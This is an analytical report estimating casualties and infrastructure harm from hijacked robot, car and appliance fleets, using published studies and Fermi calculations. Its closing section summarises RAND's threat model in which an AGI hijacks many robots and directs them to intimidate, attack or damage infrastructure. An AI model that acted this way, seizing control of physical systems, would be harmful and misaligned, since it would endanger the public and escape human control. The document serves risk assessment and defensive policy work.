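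Studies of computers support the general idea. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (2026) reports a simulation in which an infection reached about 90% of unprotected machines after ten steps, while strong antivirus controls held it to 20–30%. Simulations leave out much of what happens in real networks, but *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014) used data from Conficker, a worm that infected large numbers of Windows computers. Conficker spread very easily among neighbouring machines, which tended to have similar software, but needed more than 10 million random attempts on the wider internet for each new infection. A depot full of identical robots would be much more like the neighbouring machines.

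An infected computer took an average of 156 minutes to recover from Conficker, about as long as many humanoids can run on one charge. People would presumably notice a violent robot sooner than a computer worm, but a robot that carried the infection without misbehaving could go unnoticed for much longer. The model is also of little use for a hijack through a maker's servers, which could reach every connected robot directly, so keeping the robots apart would not help.

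### The remote shutdown dilemma

A command that could stop every robot in a fleet would be the fastest way to end a hijack, but it would also give attackers another channel to every robot. If that channel could only stop the robots, an attacker who gained access to it could freeze the fleet, much as Baidu's taxis froze in Wuhan, and any humanoids that lost power would fall over. If it could also steer the robots or change their software, access to it could be enough to hijack them.

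Vermeer and colleagues list possible policies for mobile robots, including requirements for wireless receivers and safe-shutdown modes. A malfunctioning robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and finally move to a safe place to wait for repair. The list also includes a secure wireless link through which authorised people could direct a hijacked robot away from danger.

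The same list includes a ban on robots receiving wireless signals from unauthorised sources. The ban would still allow an encrypted channel for a human controller or a supervising authority. It would remove many routes into a robot, but the remaining channel would become a more valuable target. Vermeer and colleagues present these policies as examples and say that implementing them would require careful attention to the trade-offs.

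A shutdown channel would be safest if it could do nothing except stop the robot, ran on hardware separate from the main computer, and used different keys for different groups of robots. Without separate hardware, a hijacker could block the shutdown command. For a humanoid, the separate hardware would also need to lower the robot to the ground safely, which is harder than switching off a motor. An attacker who stole one group's key could stop only that group.

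If remote shutdown cut the time attackers had to do harm from four hours to ten minutes, a 96% reduction, harm would probably fall by less than 96%, because the first few minutes, before people had moved away, might be the most dangerous. The shutdown channel would still be worth having unless it made hijacks much more likely or attackers could easily disable it.

Vermeer and colleagues also propose that robots receive software updates only by wire, while docked at an authorised charging station. An attacker could then no longer use the update channel to replace the software on a moving robot. Robots that charge every few hours would still get urgent fixes fairly quickly. But if the stations downloaded updates automatically from the maker, an attacker who had compromised the maker could still infect most of the fleet within a day. Holding each update at the station for a while would give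 the maker time to catch a malicious one, but it would also delay urgent fixes and leave robots exposed for longer.

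## How many people could a hijacked fleet hurt directly?

Only one published estimate of how many people a large hijacked fleet of ordinary machines would kill seems to show its calculation, and it is about cars. Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch* (2019) warned that a rush-hour hack of internet-connected cars in the United States could kill about 3,000 people. The calculation multiplies the same kinds of factor as D = N × c × e × k, so it is a good way to test the method before applying it to robots.

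### How Consumer Watchdog reached 3,000

Consumer Watchdog's estimate concerns ordinary cars with human drivers. The group doubted that anyone could infect millions of cars at once, so it imagined an attacker spreading malware over weeks or months and setting it to disable brakes and airbags across the country at the same moment. The table applies the estimate's steps to the three million cars a leading carmaker sells in the US each year.

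| Step | Value | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars sharing the flaw | one model year | 3,000,000 | Approximate yearly sales |
| Cars infected | 80% | 2,400,000 | Assumption |
| Infected cars on the road | 7% | 168,000 | A 2009 travel survey |
| Those that crash | 80% | 134,400 | Assumption |
| Deaths | 1 per 200 crashes | 672 | 2016 crash statistics |
| Deaths after allowing for malice | about 4.5 times higher | 3,000 | Judgment |

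In the formula, N is three million, c is 0.8 and e is 0.07. The value of k is 0.004 because four-fifths of the exposed cars crash and one crash in 200 kills someone. This gives about one death per 4,500 vulnerable cars.

Consumer Watchdog then raised the rate to one death per 1,000 cars, reasoning that the airbags would be off, the attacker might steer some cars deliberately, and ambulances might not reach everyone in time. These are good reasons to expect deadlier crashes, but they don't show that the increase would be 4.5-fold, and Consumer Watchdog admits that the effect is hard to predict. This step accounts for more than three-quarters of the 3,000 deaths. Without it, the toll would be below a thousand and the attack would not count as a mass-casualty event.

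### Does the figure hold up?

Newer crash data raise the basic estimate from 672 deaths to about 850. *Quick Facts 2024*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists 39,254 deaths in 6,180,241 police-reported crashes, or one death per 157 crashes.

A second correction could lower the estimate. Consumer Watchdog treats each hacked car as a separate crash, but the average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, according to figures from the National Safety Council, a US non-profit. If hacked cars mostly hit each other, the estimate falls to about 480 deaths. But one carmaker's model year is only about 1% of US vehicles, so most hacked cars would hit cars that weren't hacked, and 850 is probably closer.

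To reach 3,000 deaths, one in 45 crashes would have to kill someone, which is 3.5 times the 2024 rate. Without airbags, crashes on fast roads might be that deadly, but rush-hour traffic is often slow. The assumption that 80% of the cars would crash also looks high, since many drivers could still steer to the side of the road. Some cars might also stop themselves. Peter Yunker, who studied hacked traffic at Georgia Tech, told StateScoop he hoped cars would shut down if they detected a hack.

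After two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet in 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, about half as many as Consumer Watchdog's three million. A hack of that fleet would kill about 300 people at Consumer Watchdog's basic rate and 1,400 at its higher one. The range for a single carmaker is therefore a few hundred to a few thousand deaths, and 3,000 is a pessimistic figure within it.

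Consumer Watchdog didn't estimate injuries. At the 2024 rate of injuries per crash, 134,400 crashes would injure about 53,000 people, as many as are injured on US roads in eight ordinary days. Treating them all at once would be much harder than treating them over eight days.

### Who made the estimate, and who objected

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group in Los Angeles, worked for five months with car industry engineers and technologists, more than 20 of them according to The Hans India. It did not name them, so outsiders can't check their expertise. The group also had a reason to choose an alarming number, because it was campaigning for a 50-cent switch that would disconnect a car from the internet. But it published its assumptions, which makes its estimate much easier to correct than most warnings about hacked machines.

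Gloria Bergquist of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers objected to the timing of the warning, according to *Report Warns Of Possible Mass Casualties From Automotive Cyberattacks* (Lawrence, 2019). She said that groups often seek attention just before the August security conferences in Las Vegas, and that carmakers were building in more protection.

Security companies were divided. In SecurityWeek's *Connected Cars Could be a Threat to National Security, Group Claims*, Dmitry Kurbatov of Positive Technologies pointed out that the known car hacks were well-organised laboratory tests, not real incidents. David Barzilai of Karamba Security, which sells protection for cars, agreed that any model could be hacked with enough time and resources, but he thought an attacker could also disable the proposed switch. None of these critics challenged the arithmetic, which is the weakest part of the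 estimate.

Much larger claims have even less support. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said a hostile country could "kill millions of civilians by hacking cars", according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue hackers and hostile states could 'kill millions' using hijacked cars* (2017). The article gives no calculation, and Rob Wainwright, then head of the European police agency Europol, called such comments sensationalist. Even if an attacker hijacked all 309 million vehicles registered in the US, Consumer Watchdog's higher rate would give about 309,000 deaths. Killing millions would require a rate several times higher and an attack on every make at once.

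In *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 RAND study of who would be liable when self-driving cars are hacked, Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of these cars "running amok". They consider this unlikely and give no death toll. There seems to be no later estimate for cars that shows how it was derived, and no estimate at all for humanoids.

### A first estimate for humanoids

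The same method works for humanoids, but every value below is an illustrative assumption. The first calculation is for one maker's fleet today:

D = 20,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × k = 1,000 × k

If an attacker controls half of a fleet of 20,000 robots, and a tenth of those are operating near people, 1,000 hijacked robots are in a position to hurt someone. If k, the average number of people each of these robots kills, is between 0.01 and 0.1, they would kill 10 to 100 people. With the same assumptions, a fleet of 500,000 around 2030 would have 25,000 hijacked robots near people, and they would kill 250 to 2,500.

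The fleet sizes are the most certain values. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Some will be in storage or broken, so slightly fewer than 20,000 are in use. Current forecasts imply that the largest fleet in 2030 will have 300,000 to a million robots, and the 2030 figure used here is near the middle of that range.

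There is no direct evidence for c in humanoids. At most 45% of the Shark vacuums that a researcher saw in one day sent a reply linked to the command feature. This suggests that half of a fleet is a reasonable guess for a hijack through a maker's servers. A patient attacker who infected robots over several months could hijack more, and Consumer Watchdog assumed 80% for that reason. A flaw in only one of AgiBot's product lines would expose a much smaller share.

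### How many would be near people?

The exposed share, e, depends on where the robots work and what time it is. Counterpoint Research's data for the first half of 2026 put 19% of new humanoids in service and guidance, 18% in factories and warehouses, and most of the rest in entertainment, research and data production. Suppose that at a random moment 40% of the service robots are running beside people, along with 20% of those in factories and warehouses and 5% of the others. Then

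e = (0.19 × 0.4) + (0.18 × 0.2) + (0.63 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

If all three percentages doubled at a busy hour, e would be about 0.29. Consumer Watchdog's car estimate follows a similar pattern, with only 7% of cars on the road even at the daily peak. So e = 0.1 is reasonable for a hijack at a random time but too low for the middle of a working day, when the estimates above would nearly triple.

Exposure is also rising. Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026), citing Counterpoint's next set of figures, attributes most of the third quarter's growth in shipments to robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. If that continues, e could be 0.3 or 0.4 by 2030, even on an average afternoon. Using today's 0.1 for 2030 probably underestimates the danger more than any other assumption here.

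### How often would an exposed robot kill?

The value of k is the hardest to defend because nobody has measured it. We can divide it into three probabilities: that the robot hits or traps someone before they get away, that the injury is serious, and that a serious injury is fatal. For simplicity, we assume each robot hurts at most one person.

In a milder case, 30% of exposed robots hit someone, 20% of those people are seriously injured, and 20% of the seriously injured die. Multiplying these gives a k of 0.012. In a severe case, the chances are 60%, 40% and 40%, which gives 0.096. These are close to the 0.01 and 0.1 used above. Leaving out the chance of death gives a rough estimate of serious injuries.

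| Result (illustrative) | Today, milder | Today, severe | 2030, milder | 2030, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed robots | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| People hit or trapped | 300 | 600 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Seriously injured, including deaths | 60 | 240 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Deaths | 12 | 96 | 300 | 2,400 |

The severe case's k of 0.1 looks too high for today's robots. Consumer Watchdog's basic k for cars is 0.004, and its pessimistic estimate works out at about 0.018. A k of 0.1 would make a humanoid more than five times as deadly as a hacked car in the pessimistic estimate, even though a moving car has over a thousand times as much energy. A humanoid can aim at people, which a car without brakes can't do, but this seems unlikely to make up for such a large difference in energy.

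The robots' size is another reason for doubt. About three-quarters of the humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were not full-size, and small ones would rarely kill an adult. If the small ones killed almost nobody, each exposed full-size robot would have to kill 0.4 people on average for the whole fleet's k to reach 0.1.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba, thinks humanoid robots are too clumsy to do what their makers promise. In a blog post quoted by Fortune, he argues that today's designs "will not learn how to be dexterous" despite billions in investment. Fortune notes that his view may not apply to a robot under remote control, and hitting a bystander takes less dexterity than folding laundry. But a clumsy robot would still have trouble chasing people through doorways and around furniture.

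Most people could also walk away from a robot swinging its arms. If 10% of exposed robots hit someone, 10% of those hits caused serious injuries and 10% of the serious injuries were fatal, k would be 0.001. Today's fleet would then kill about one person, and the 2030 fleet about 25.

A much higher k is plausible in care homes, where one robot might reach several frail people who can't leave. Care homes probably have only a small part of today's fleet, so they raise the average only slightly. They would raise it much more if makers sold large numbers of full-size humanoids for elderly care.

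A fair range for k is therefore 0.001 to 0.1, and the lower half is more likely for the robots now in use. That puts the toll from one maker's fleet today at between 1 and 100 deaths, or up to about 300 if the hijack came at a busy hour and the severe case were right.

### Which assumption matters most?

The next table starts from a 2030 estimate of 250 deaths, with k at 0.01, and changes one factor at a time. The ranges are judgments.

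| Factor | Range | Deaths | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, fleet size | 300,000 to 1 million | 150 to 500 | about 3 |
| c, share captured | 0.1 to 0.9 | 50 to 450 | 9 |
| e, share exposed | 0.05 to 0.4 | 125 to 1,000 | 8 |
| k, deaths per exposed robot | 0.001 to 0.1 | 25 to 2,500 | 100 |

The estimate depends far more on k, the number of deaths per exposed robot, than on any other input. The growth of the largest fleet from 20,000 to 500,000 robots, a factor of 25, changes the result less than the uncertainty in k. A few good impact tests and some evidence of how bystanders react would therefore improve the estimate more than better sales forecasts.

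The estimate for 2030 ranges from one or two deaths, with every factor at its lowest value, to 36,000, with every factor at its highest. Neither extreme is a sensible forecast, because four independent guesses are unlikely to all be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. The usual way to combine such errors is to add the squares of their ranges on a logarithmic scale and take the square root. This gives a range of about 15 to 4,000 deaths, with uncertainty in k accounting for two-thirds of the spread.

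However, the factors may not be independent. An attacker skilled enough to capture most of a fleet might also choose a busy hour and write software that finds people, which would raise c, e and k together. Results near the top of the range are therefore more likely than calculated, though they would require an attacker much more capable than anyone in the public record.

A hijack around 2030 could plausibly become a mass-casualty event. With e at 0.1, a thousand people would die if k were 0.04, or one death for every 25 exposed robots. With e at 0.3, k would need to be only about 0.013, or one death for every 75. For today's largest fleet to kill a thousand people, every exposed robot would have to kill one person on average, or one in three would at a busy hour. That isn't credible, because most of these robots are small and most are in laboratories, shows and training centres.

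### Home robots and industrial arms

For vacuum cleaners, N and e can both be high, but k is almost zero. A hijack of ten million vacuums might trip some frail owners, causing a few fatal falls and many more bruises, but most of the harm would be to privacy.

A few other household machines are more dangerous. A hijacked fleet of heavy yard robots could kill people, but a reasonable guess is only a handful, because there are only thousands of these robots, they run for part of the day and their owners are often indoors. IOActive (2026) also found that someone 70 metres away could turn off the suction of a window-cleaning robot while it worked. A robot that fell from a high window could kill a passer-by, but an attacker would have to be near each building and so could not hijack thousands at once.

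Unlike vacuums, industrial arms have a high k but few people in reach. Capturing many of them at once would also be hard, because they vary in age and software, and many are on networks separate from the internet. An attacker would often have to break into one factory at a time, so c would be small even for a maker with half a million arms in use.

People can get close to collaborative arms more easily because these robots work without cages. IOActive's researchers remotely hacked the software of Universal Robots' arms and turned off key safety features, according to Fortune (2017). Because these arms are fairly weak, a simultaneous hijack would probably cause many hand and arm injuries but few deaths, unless the robots were holding something sharp.

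Because of these differences, multiplying all the world's robots by a worst-case death rate is misleading. There are perhaps 100 million home robots and five million industrial ones. If each killed 0.1 people, the severe value for a humanoid, more than ten million people would die, which is a global catastrophe by the definition used here. But this calculation assumes that one flaw affects every make, that every robot is switched on and beside someone, and that a robot vacuum is as deadly as a full-size humanoid. Most robots are weak, and the strong types are mostly fenced off or few in number. A sound estimate requires calculating the harm from each fleet separately, and adding fleets together only if one attacker could plausibly take them all.

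### How this compares with ordinary deaths

The severe estimate for today's humanoid fleet, 100 deaths, is slightly below the average daily toll on US roads in 2024, which was 107. NHTSA estimates that the total for 2025 was lower, at 36,640, or about 100 a day. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) puts the worldwide total for 2025 at 1.16 million, or nearly 3,200 a day. At that rate, the upper estimate for 2030, 2,500 deaths, equals about 19 hours of road deaths worldwide.

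Robots killed about 1.6 people a year in American workplaces over the period Layne studied, so a hijack that killed ten people would match about six years of those deaths.

Comparing one attack with a yearly toll also requires a guess about how often attacks happen. If a hijack killed 250 people once a decade, the average would be 25 deaths a year, far fewer than die on the roads. But people and governments don't respond to averages. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about as many people as now die on US roads in four weeks, yet the government grounded American air traffic for days. A robot hijack with a far smaller toll could make people switch off every robot of that make, and perhaps of other makes too.

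The estimates leave out several things that could raise the toll. They cover one maker's fleet and one harm window, so an attacker who broke into several makers' fleets, or who struck again after owners switched their robots back on, would do more harm. They exclude police and military robots, some of which may carry weapons. They also assume that the injured receive normal treatment, which might not be possible if hospitals were overwhelmed, though hospitals might cope better with scattered victims than with the same number in one city. They also exclude indirect harm, such as deaths from blocked roads or lost power.

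## Could the harm spread through roads, power and essential services?

Robots could cause indirect harm by blocking something people need, overloading it or stopping its supply. Researchers have simulated the effects on roads and power grids. The best evidence about dependence on robots comes from failures of ordinary computers.

### How stalled cars cut up a city

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated what would happen if many cars stopped at the same moment. The simulated drivers kept a safe distance and changed lanes when it helped. After 100 seconds of ordinary driving on a three-lane road, the researchers froze a random share of the cars. They repeated this at every level of traffic from nearly empty to bumper to bumper. All traffic stopped in about 85% of the runs and moved much more slowly in the rest.

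In these simulations the road closed at once, rather than gradually as in an ordinary jam, because some of the stopped cars happened to line up across every lane without a gap wide enough to drive through. Physicists use the term percolation for the way scattered obstacles join to form an unbroken barrier. Whether this happens depends on the number of stopped cars per kilometre of lane, and hardly at all on how many other cars are on the road.

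Vivek and colleagues derived a formula for the chance of a blockage. They count two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes as a barrier if their centres are less than s = 14 metres apart, which is twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. On a road of length L, the chance that a random pair is this close is

q = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

A road with ℓ lanes needs ℓ − 1 of these pairs in a row to block it. If each lane has n stopped cars, there are n^ℓ ways to pick one car from each lane, so the chance that at least one combination blocks the road is

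P = 1 − (1 − q^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ)

For a kilometre of two-lane road with six stopped cars in each lane, q is 0.028 and there are 36 combinations, so P is about 64%. Adding a third lane with six more stopped cars lowers P to about 15%. The formula closely matched the simulations and also held for the recorded positions of American drivers.

The researchers then blocked streets at random on a map of Manhattan, each with probability P for its length and number of lanes. With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the street network broke into islands of similar size, and above 20 almost every street was impassable. Access to hospitals and fire stations collapsed at around the same density as the network.

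Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) expresses these densities as shares of traffic. Stalling 20% of cars at rush hour would stop all movement across the city, while stalling 10% would leave traffic barely moving and prevent ambulances and fire engines from getting through quickly. Even a small hack could seriously disrupt one district. In one run, 2,500 stalled cars left most of Manhattan connected but blocked more than 70% of the roads just south of Central Park.

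### How far to trust the Manhattan result

The result is too optimistic because Vivek and colleagues left out panic, drivers who leave their cars and walk in the road, and traffic that spills from blocked streets into open ones. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues included spillover in a follow-up, *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, and found that even a small share of stalled cars causes serious gridlock if the cars stay in the road long enough. They call the 20% figure an upper bound. Cities without a regular street grid, such as Boston, might also do worse than Manhattan because they have fewer alternative routes.

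Other simplifications make the result too pessimistic. The formula treats every single-lane street as blocked even if only a few cars stall. It describes only the immediate aftermath, before drivers push cars aside and tow trucks arrive. Paramedics could also walk the last few streets.

An attacker would also have to stall a large number of cars. Each of the four largest carmakers accounts for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that disabling all of one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the city's road network. But only about 40% of US vehicles could connect to the internet, according to the follow-up. If the same share of the maker's cars were connected, hijacking all the connected ones would stall about 4% of traffic. The connected share is rising as newer cars replace older ones, so this protection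 is weakening.

The researchers suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. If 20 networks each served 5% of the cars, a hack of any one network would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up Manhattan's road network. Giving each region its own servers and keys would limit a hack of a robot fleet in the same way.

Vivek and colleagues don't estimate deaths, but the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States gives a rough guide. It raised deaths from causes other than accidents by about 25%, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026). Just under 30 of Manhattan's roughly 1.6 million residents die on an ordinary day, so a 25% rise would mean about seven more deaths for each day of gridlock. That estimate is probably too high for blocked roads alone, because the blackout also stopped lifts and air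 conditioning. Gridlock would have to last a very long time, or affect many cities at once, to become a mass-casualty event.

### Robots on pavements and in corridors

Robots that move on pavements could not break up a city's street network today. They are smaller than cars, and two people can drag away a 35 kg humanoid but not a car with locked wheels. There are also too few of them. In Manhattan, 2,500 stalled cars were not enough to break up the network. The largest humanoid fleet has about 20,000 robots, but they are spread over many cities and most are indoors.

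Hijacked robots that kept walking into traffic would be harder to clear than robots that stopped. Drivers would brake for them, and a few dozen robots could close a major junction until their batteries ran out or the police removed them. That might delay some ambulances for a few hours, but the disruption would be local.

Buildings are easier to block than multi-lane roads because one obstacle can close a narrow corridor or a lift. A handful of heavy delivery robots that stopped in a hospital's lift doorways could delay patients on their way to surgery. Staff could usually move the robots within minutes, unless the machines were too heavy to push or resisted being moved.

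### Robots charging together

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. If it falls too far, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, a step called load shedding. If that fails, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid may lose power.

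In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) warned that someone who controlled enough networked air conditioners and heaters could cause local outages and, at worst, large blackouts. In one of their simulations, a 1% rise in demand on the Polish grid caused 263 transmission lines to fail.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, 2019) found this result surprising, because grid operators must be able to lose their largest power station without a blackout. Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve for this, almost four times a 1% rise in its peak demand. They simulated a large North American grid and included protective equipment that the earlier study had left out. A 1% rise in demand, equivalent to switching on about 822,000 air conditioners, did no harm. A 10% rise triggered load shedding, and a 30% rise split the grid into islands, but neither caused a complete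 blackout.

The critics assumed that the devices were spread evenly across the grid and that its protections worked as intended. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah replied in *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) that an attacker who knew more about the grid and its condition could do more damage. Cardenas was also one of the original critics, so the reply refines their work rather than reviving the first warning.

*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) modelled Great Britain's grid and found that a sudden rise in demand of about 1,030 MW would trigger load shedding, or about 1,540 MW if the grid had 500 MW of fast-acting batteries. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) concluded that the heat pumps, batteries and other flexible equipment that companies already control remotely in Sweden might be enough to disrupt the national grid.

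On 22 July 2026, a fault on a power line in Virginia made many data centres switch to backup power at once, which cut demand on the grid by about 3,800 MW. PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains that thousands of devices reacted in the same way because data centre companies had copied the same designs from site to site. Robots that share one charging program could also all react at once, even without an attacker.

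The table converts these totals into numbers of robots, assuming each draws 1 kW while charging. A million robots charging at once would draw 1 GW (1,000 MW), about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

| Sudden change | Size | Equivalent in charging robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rise, North American simulation | 823 MW | 0.8 million | No protection needed |
| Rise in demand, British simulation | 1,030 MW | 1 million | Load shedding |
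| Loss of generation, Sweden, 2023 | 2,130 MW | 2.1 million | Reserves restored the balance |
| Loss of generation, Spain, 2025 | 2,200 MW | 2.2 million | Blackout across Spain and Portugal |
| Loss of demand, Virginia, 2026 | 3,800 MW | 3.8 million | Balance restored in nine minutes |
| 10% rise, North American simulation | 8,230 MW | 8.2 million | Load shedding, no blackout |

The Swedish and Spanish losses were almost the same size but had opposite results, so size alone doesn't determine whether a loss causes a blackout. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that Spain lost its 2.2 GW within 20 seconds. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including poor voltage control and power stations disconnecting one after another. A grid that is already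 in trouble might collapse after a sudden change that a healthy grid would absorb.

A million robots could therefore matter to a grid the size of Britain's, but only if they were all on that grid, plugged in and not fully charged. Today's largest humanoid fleet would draw about 20 MW worldwide. If an attacker controlled half of a million-robot fleet in 2030, and 30% of those robots were at a charger with room in their batteries, they would draw 150 MW, spread over several countries. Ten million robot vacuums charging at perhaps 30 W each would add 300 MW, also spread around the world. Electric cars are a much greater concern, since a home charger typically draws about 7 kW. Robots could also attack infrastructure physically, as in RAND's worst scenario, but this would require far more capable control than making them charge on command.

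Short delays would reduce the danger further. When Maksud and Lakshminarayana spread the same rise in demand over five seconds, load shedding began almost a minute later in the British model. Chargers that each waited a few random seconds before starting would have a similar effect, if a hijacker couldn't remove the delay.

Officials have begun to treat remote control of electricity demand as a security matter. An expert at a US government energy laboratory considered such attacks unlikely but thought the risk might grow, according to Route Fifty (2019). The UK government's *Large load controllers*, updated in March 2026, sets out a plan to impose cyber security duties on any organisation that can control 300 MW or more of smart appliances. A fleet of 300,000 robots charging at 1 kW each would reach that threshold, though it is unclear whether robot chargers would count.

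### How many people die in a blackout?

The blackout in Spain and Portugal shows the harm a large power failure can cause. It cut off electricity to nearly 60 million people, most of them for about ten hours. Officials attributed eight deaths to it, some from generator fumes or from fires people had lit for light or heat.

Konstantinoudis and Riou compared deaths that week with the number expected from previous years. They estimate that 167 more people than usual, many of them women over 85, died in Spain by the end of the second day after the blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, a separate analysis, estimated 84 and 83 extra deaths in Spain on the two days after the blackout. The excess was no longer clear over the whole week, perhaps because some victims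 were so frail they would have died within days anyway.

The toll was well short of a mass-casualty event, but the weather was mild. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that deaths rose about 11% in the first three days of a hot-weather outage near Tokyo, though the affected districts already had more deaths than their neighbours. In Spain, deaths rose 2.4%. An 11% increase there would have meant about 770 extra deaths, and a 25% increase, like the one in 2003, about 1,700.

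A national blackout at a bad time could therefore kill more people than today's largest humanoid fleet is estimated to be able to kill directly. But for many years, a robot fleet is unlikely to cause such a blackout unless the grid is already close to failing.

### Switching every robot off

After a hijack, the safest response might be to switch off every robot of the same make until the maker could prove they were clean, but all their work would then stop at the same time.

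The nearest precedent is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, when the security software company sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Nobody had attacked the computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the crashes also disrupted banks, ports and emergency services. Crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so somebody had to go to each one to repair it.

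In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to see which US hospitals had lost services. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. The internet scans couldn't show whether anyone died. Tully and colleagues also point out that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers, and that doing so makes medical errors more likely.

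Robots currently do much less essential work than computers, so losing them would mostly slow things down. In July 2021, for example, three robots collided and started a fire in one of the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouses in London. The site closed for several days and Ocado had to cancel orders, but customers could still go to a supermarket. Shoppers would have had a harder time if most supermarkets had depended on the same robots.

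The effect of a shutdown depends on how much of the work robots do and how much of it people could take over at short notice:

shortfall = share of work done by robots × share of that work people can't take over

Suppose robots do 5% of a hospital's essential work, and staff can cover nine-tenths of it if the robots stop. The shortfall is 0.5%, which patients might not notice. If robots do 50% of the work and staff can cover only three-tenths of it, the shortfall is 35%, and the hospital would have to turn patients away. That shortfall is 70 times larger than the first, although the robots' share of the work is only 10 times larger.

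These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect the two factors to rise together. When a hospital first buys delivery robots, its porters are still there. Ten years later most will have left, new staff will never have learned the routes, and the building may have been redesigned around the machines. Managers who keep spare workers for a rare shutdown lose much of the saving that led them to buy robots. Regular drills without robots would preserve some skills more cheaply, but they wouldn't provide enough people.

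### How long would the disruption last?

Past failures lasted anything from minutes to weeks.

| Case | What people lost | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia data centres, 2026 | Almost nothing | Nine minutes to restore the balance | Grid operators reduced generation |
| San Francisco robotaxis, 2025 | Clear roads at some junctions | Less than a day | Waymo suspended its service |
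| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Power for nearly 60 million people | About 10 hours, and up to 17 | Operators restarted the grid |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Some services at 759 US hospitals | Mostly under 6 hours, but over 48 for about 8% | Staff repaired computers by hand |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Almost 20,000 UK hospital appointments | Four days | Staff restored the computers |
| Successful cyberattacks on hospitals | Many computer systems | Over three weeks on average | Staff rebuilt the systems |

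The last Iberian customers waited 17 hours for power to return, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC. The WannaCry computer worm hit 50 British hospitals, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average for hospital cyberattacks at more than 24 days.

Disruption was shortest where a few people in a control room could fix the problem for everyone. It lasted longer where staff had to visit each machine, and longest after attacks, when nobody could trust the machines until specialists had checked them. A hijacked robot fleet could fall into any of these groups. If the attacker had only stolen an account, the maker could block it and have the robots working again the same day. If the attacker had changed the software on every robot, the maker might have to send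 someone to each one, because it couldn't trust the update channel.

Suppose a maker has 200 technicians who can each check and restore five robots a day. They would need 20 days to restore a fleet of 20,000. A thousand technicians working at the same rate would need 100 days for a fleet of 500,000. The maker could train owners to do some of the work and send technicians to hospitals first, but many services would still be without their robots for weeks.

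## Would control by a capable AI make the harm civilization-scale?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, might easily steer thousands of robots at once, which a human attacker would struggle to do. It might also break into several makes of robot and attack other systems at the same time. That could make a hijack much deadlier, but on current forecasts for 2030 the robots would still be too few, and run for too short a time, to threaten civilization by themselves. The larger dangers are what else an AGI could control and, later, robots that could do the work that keeps AI running.

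### RAND's argument that AI raises the stakes

Vermeer and colleagues make the fullest argument that AI could turn a hijack into a catastrophe. They compare a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee because it is already inside the home, office or plant where it works. An AGI, they argue, could exploit a flaw that many robots share, give them all a goal and leave them to pursue it intelligently.

They worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects skillfully and run an AGI model on board. They think a robot without the computing power to run one would probably be less useful to such an attacker. Their table of possible attacks, reworded here, lists who might carry out each attack and how bad it could be.

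| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Threats to leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General war |
| Organised groups | Threats to rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

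In Vermeer and colleagues' main example, hijacked robots and vehicles damage fuel and transport infrastructure around a major American port and delay emergency services.

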